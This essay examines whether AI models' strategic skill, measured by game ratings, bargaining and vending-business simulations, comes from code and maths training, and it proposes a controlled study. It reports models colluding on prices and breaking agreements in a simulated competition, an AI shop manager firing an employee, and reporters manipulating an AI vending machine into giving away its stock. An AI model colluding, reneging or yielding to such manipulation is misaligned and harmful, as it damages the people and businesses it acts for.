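Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, ratings in both board games rose by more than 400 points, while the bargaining rating stayed about the same. Opus 5.5 then improved at bargaining and got worse at both board games. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is rated 414 points above GPT-5.5 in Lines of Action but 29 points below it in bargaining. Anthropic and OpenAI both train heavily on code, so if better general reasoning reliably produced better bargaining, the bargaining ratings should have risen too.

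All these ratings call for some caution because they depend heavily on the software that connects a model to a game. After the team updated that software for eight models, Opus 4.6's overall rating rose by 101 points, although the model hadn't changed. Gemini 4 Carbon, which came first or second in every other game it played, finished last of 39 in Dots and Boxes. It used more tokens per turn there than any other model, so it may have run out of time or space.

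Bargaining ratings also span a narrower range than chess ratings, with 317 points between the best and worst models compared with 1,648 in chess. The two players keep their valuations of the items private, and because these valuations differ, a good deal can benefit both. But the leaderboard records only a win, a draw or a loss, so two models that find an excellent deal and gain equally from it are recorded as having drawn. A model's skill at finding such deals therefore hardly affects its rating.

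### Practice with a counterpart

Training against another player might improve bargaining even if general reasoning doesn't reliably do so. In *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested whether games improve strategy, rather than mathematics as in earlier self-play experiments. They trained two small models to imitate recorded dialogues from four language games.

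Two of the games, 20 Questions and Guess My City, require deduction but little thought about what the other player wants. The other two depend on thinking about the other player. In Taboo, an attacker tries to make a defender say a secret word, while the defender tries to work out the word first. In the object game, a speaker describes an object one feature at a time, choosing each feature by predicting what the listener will conclude from it. The team then tested the models on seven standard problems from game theory, such as bidding in an auction and dividing treasure among pirates.

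| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 57.7 |
| 20 Questions | 55.2 | 55.1 |
| Guess My City | 53.4 | 55.2 |
| Taboo | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Object game | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Taboo and object game | 57.2 | 61.0 |

These scores are averages. The published averages for the untrained models, 51.90 and 51.49, don't match the seven scores behind them, so the first row recalculates them. With the corrected averages, practice in deduction helped Llama but slightly hurt Qwen, while practice with a counterpart helped both. Adding RL that accounted for how the other player would adapt brought Qwen's average to 64.3.

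The effects are small, and the four games differ in more than whether they involve a counterpart. Still, the results suggest that a model learns to anticipate other people more readily by practising it than by getting better at solving puzzles.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's reasoning model o3 play Taboo. It often won as the defender, inferring the hidden word from the attacker's hints, but struggled as the attacker. The defender's puzzle has an answer, like much of what RL rewards, while the attacker must lead the other player into a mistake by predicting how that player will respond to something the attacker hasn't said yet.

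### A simulated year in business

A match of Lines of Action is short and involves no money. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. The model manages stock, prices and daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a description by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Some suppliers are hostile, and each run uses many millions of tokens.

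In September 2026 the leading models were:

| Model | Final balance | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 |

GPT-6 Astra was ahead by a wide margin, and it was also among the strongest models in both sets of games. More surprisingly, Claude Opus 4.7 came third, although it was last of 39 in Lines of Action and 36th in chess. It earned about as much as Opus 5, which beat it easily at both games. Careful bookkeeping and sensible pricing over a long period may matter more in this business than looking many moves ahead. That would fit the experiments on agents, in which practice on long tasks improved thoroughness more clearly than planning.

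Andon Labs has also run a version with rivals, described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 managed competing machines on a simulated San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. They soon began coordinating prices, but Sol undercut the minimum price it had proposed. Vending Times gives Opus 5 the highest average balance, $11,182, but that is also its score in the solo test, so the figure may not come from the competition.

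Breaking the agreement could be clever or foolish, depending on how quickly the others respond. Suppose two machines share 100 sales a day and earn $1 on each at the agreed price, so both make $50. One cuts its price by 10 cents, takes 80 of the sales and makes $72. The next day its rival matches the cut, and from then on each makes $45. The machine that cut first gains $22 on the first day and loses $5 each day after, so it is worse off within a week. Over a simulated year, a good strategist would break the deal only if it expected its rivals to be slow to notice.

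### Shops with real customers

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real premises. It leased a café in Stockholm and gave an agent named Mona a budget and full authority to run it. Two weeks later business had boomed, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). But a café run by an AI attracts curious visitors, and two weeks is too short to tell whether they return.

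The company's San Francisco store, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 and has had a harder time. Barmann (2026) reported in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* that the store's AI manager dismissed a human employee in August, and saw no clear purpose for the store beyond marketing Andon Labs. A month later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local reporter's account that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Many human shopkeepers also fail, and nobody gave a person the same site and budget for comparison.

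An earlier case involving a real vending machine is more relevant to strategy. Slashdot reports that the machine, which was run by an AI, went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated it into giving away all its stock. The simulated business includes hostile suppliers, but its designers had to imagine what those suppliers would try, while real people seeking free goods can keep inventing new approaches until one works.

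### Which parts of strategic competence the models have

Planning is the strategic skill with the strongest evidence. Leading models play small card games almost perfectly, and their lead over weaker models is largest where later events matter most. It is also well established that they can manage limited resources, at least in simulation, where they can run a business profitably for a year.

The evidence on modelling other actors is mixed. Models exploit an opponent whose strategy they can read, and some bargain much better than others, but o3 was weak at steering another player and the reporters found the vending machine easy to fool. The tests are less informative about whether models adapt to a particular opponent. In the invented card games, the models played each opponent for one deal and then forgot it. The leaderboard's poker matches last 100 hands, which leaves time to notice an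 opponent's habits, but the score does not separate that skill from other poker skills.

None of these tests measures how well a model would maintain an alliance for years or choose which business to enter. Those abilities are central to running a company or a government and are the hardest to score.

### How much could come from code and mathematics

These tests can't show that training on code and mathematics produced any strategic skill the models have. Poker, chess and negotiation appear throughout pretraining text, and some companies may also train models on them directly. Newly invented games prevent a model from remembering a solution, but Shadarevian and colleagues intended them to reward general strategic knowledge, wherever a model acquired it.

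The uneven progress of the Claude Opus models suggests that transfer between these skills is limited. If better general reasoning carried over strongly to every skill, large gains in board games should have brought at least small gains in bargaining. Opus 5.5 improved at bargaining but got worse at board games, which looks more like the result of different training than of better reasoning overall. Changes in the connecting software or in how much reasoning each model writes could also have contributed.

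### One model trained only on code and mathematics

A controlled study would give several copies of a base model with published pretraining data, such as Olmo 3, the same amount of further RL training. One copy would practise only code and mathematics, and another only games and negotiation. A third would be rewarded only for giving legal, readable moves, to measure how much of any gain comes from format. A fourth would practise code and mathematics first and then switch to negotiation. If the fourth copy needed much less negotiation practice than the one trained on games from the start, training on code and mathematics would have made strategic skill faster to learn, even if it hadn't taught the skill itself.

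Every few hundred steps, researchers would test all the copies on newly generated games, with the same limit on written reasoning:

1. Card games in which the rulebook includes the opponent's strategy.
2. The same games against a hidden strategy that stays the same for 50 deals, so that a model can learn from what it sees.
3. Negotiations in which a model's score is the value of its own deal, whether or not the other side did better.
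4. A simulated business with a rival that sometimes breaks agreements.

Opponents should be fixed programs or equilibrium players, because a rating against other models changes whenever those models do. The study would also need many matches. The twelve models in the card-game tournament played an average of about 3,400 pairs of deals each, and the ratings of the models that entered in the spring were still uncertain by about ±0.1 chips per game.

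Comparing the first two tests would be most informative. If a copy trained on code improved steadily when it could read its opponent's strategy, but not at all when it had to discover that strategy over 50 deals, it would have become better at calculation without learning to understand an opponent. If it improved at both, and at negotiation as well, practice on code would have produced some strategic skill.

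A small part of this study needs little new training. Ettinger and colleagues trained separate copies of Olmo 3 on mathematics and on code, and these copies could play the card games alongside the base model. They may be too weak, however, for a modest gain to show.
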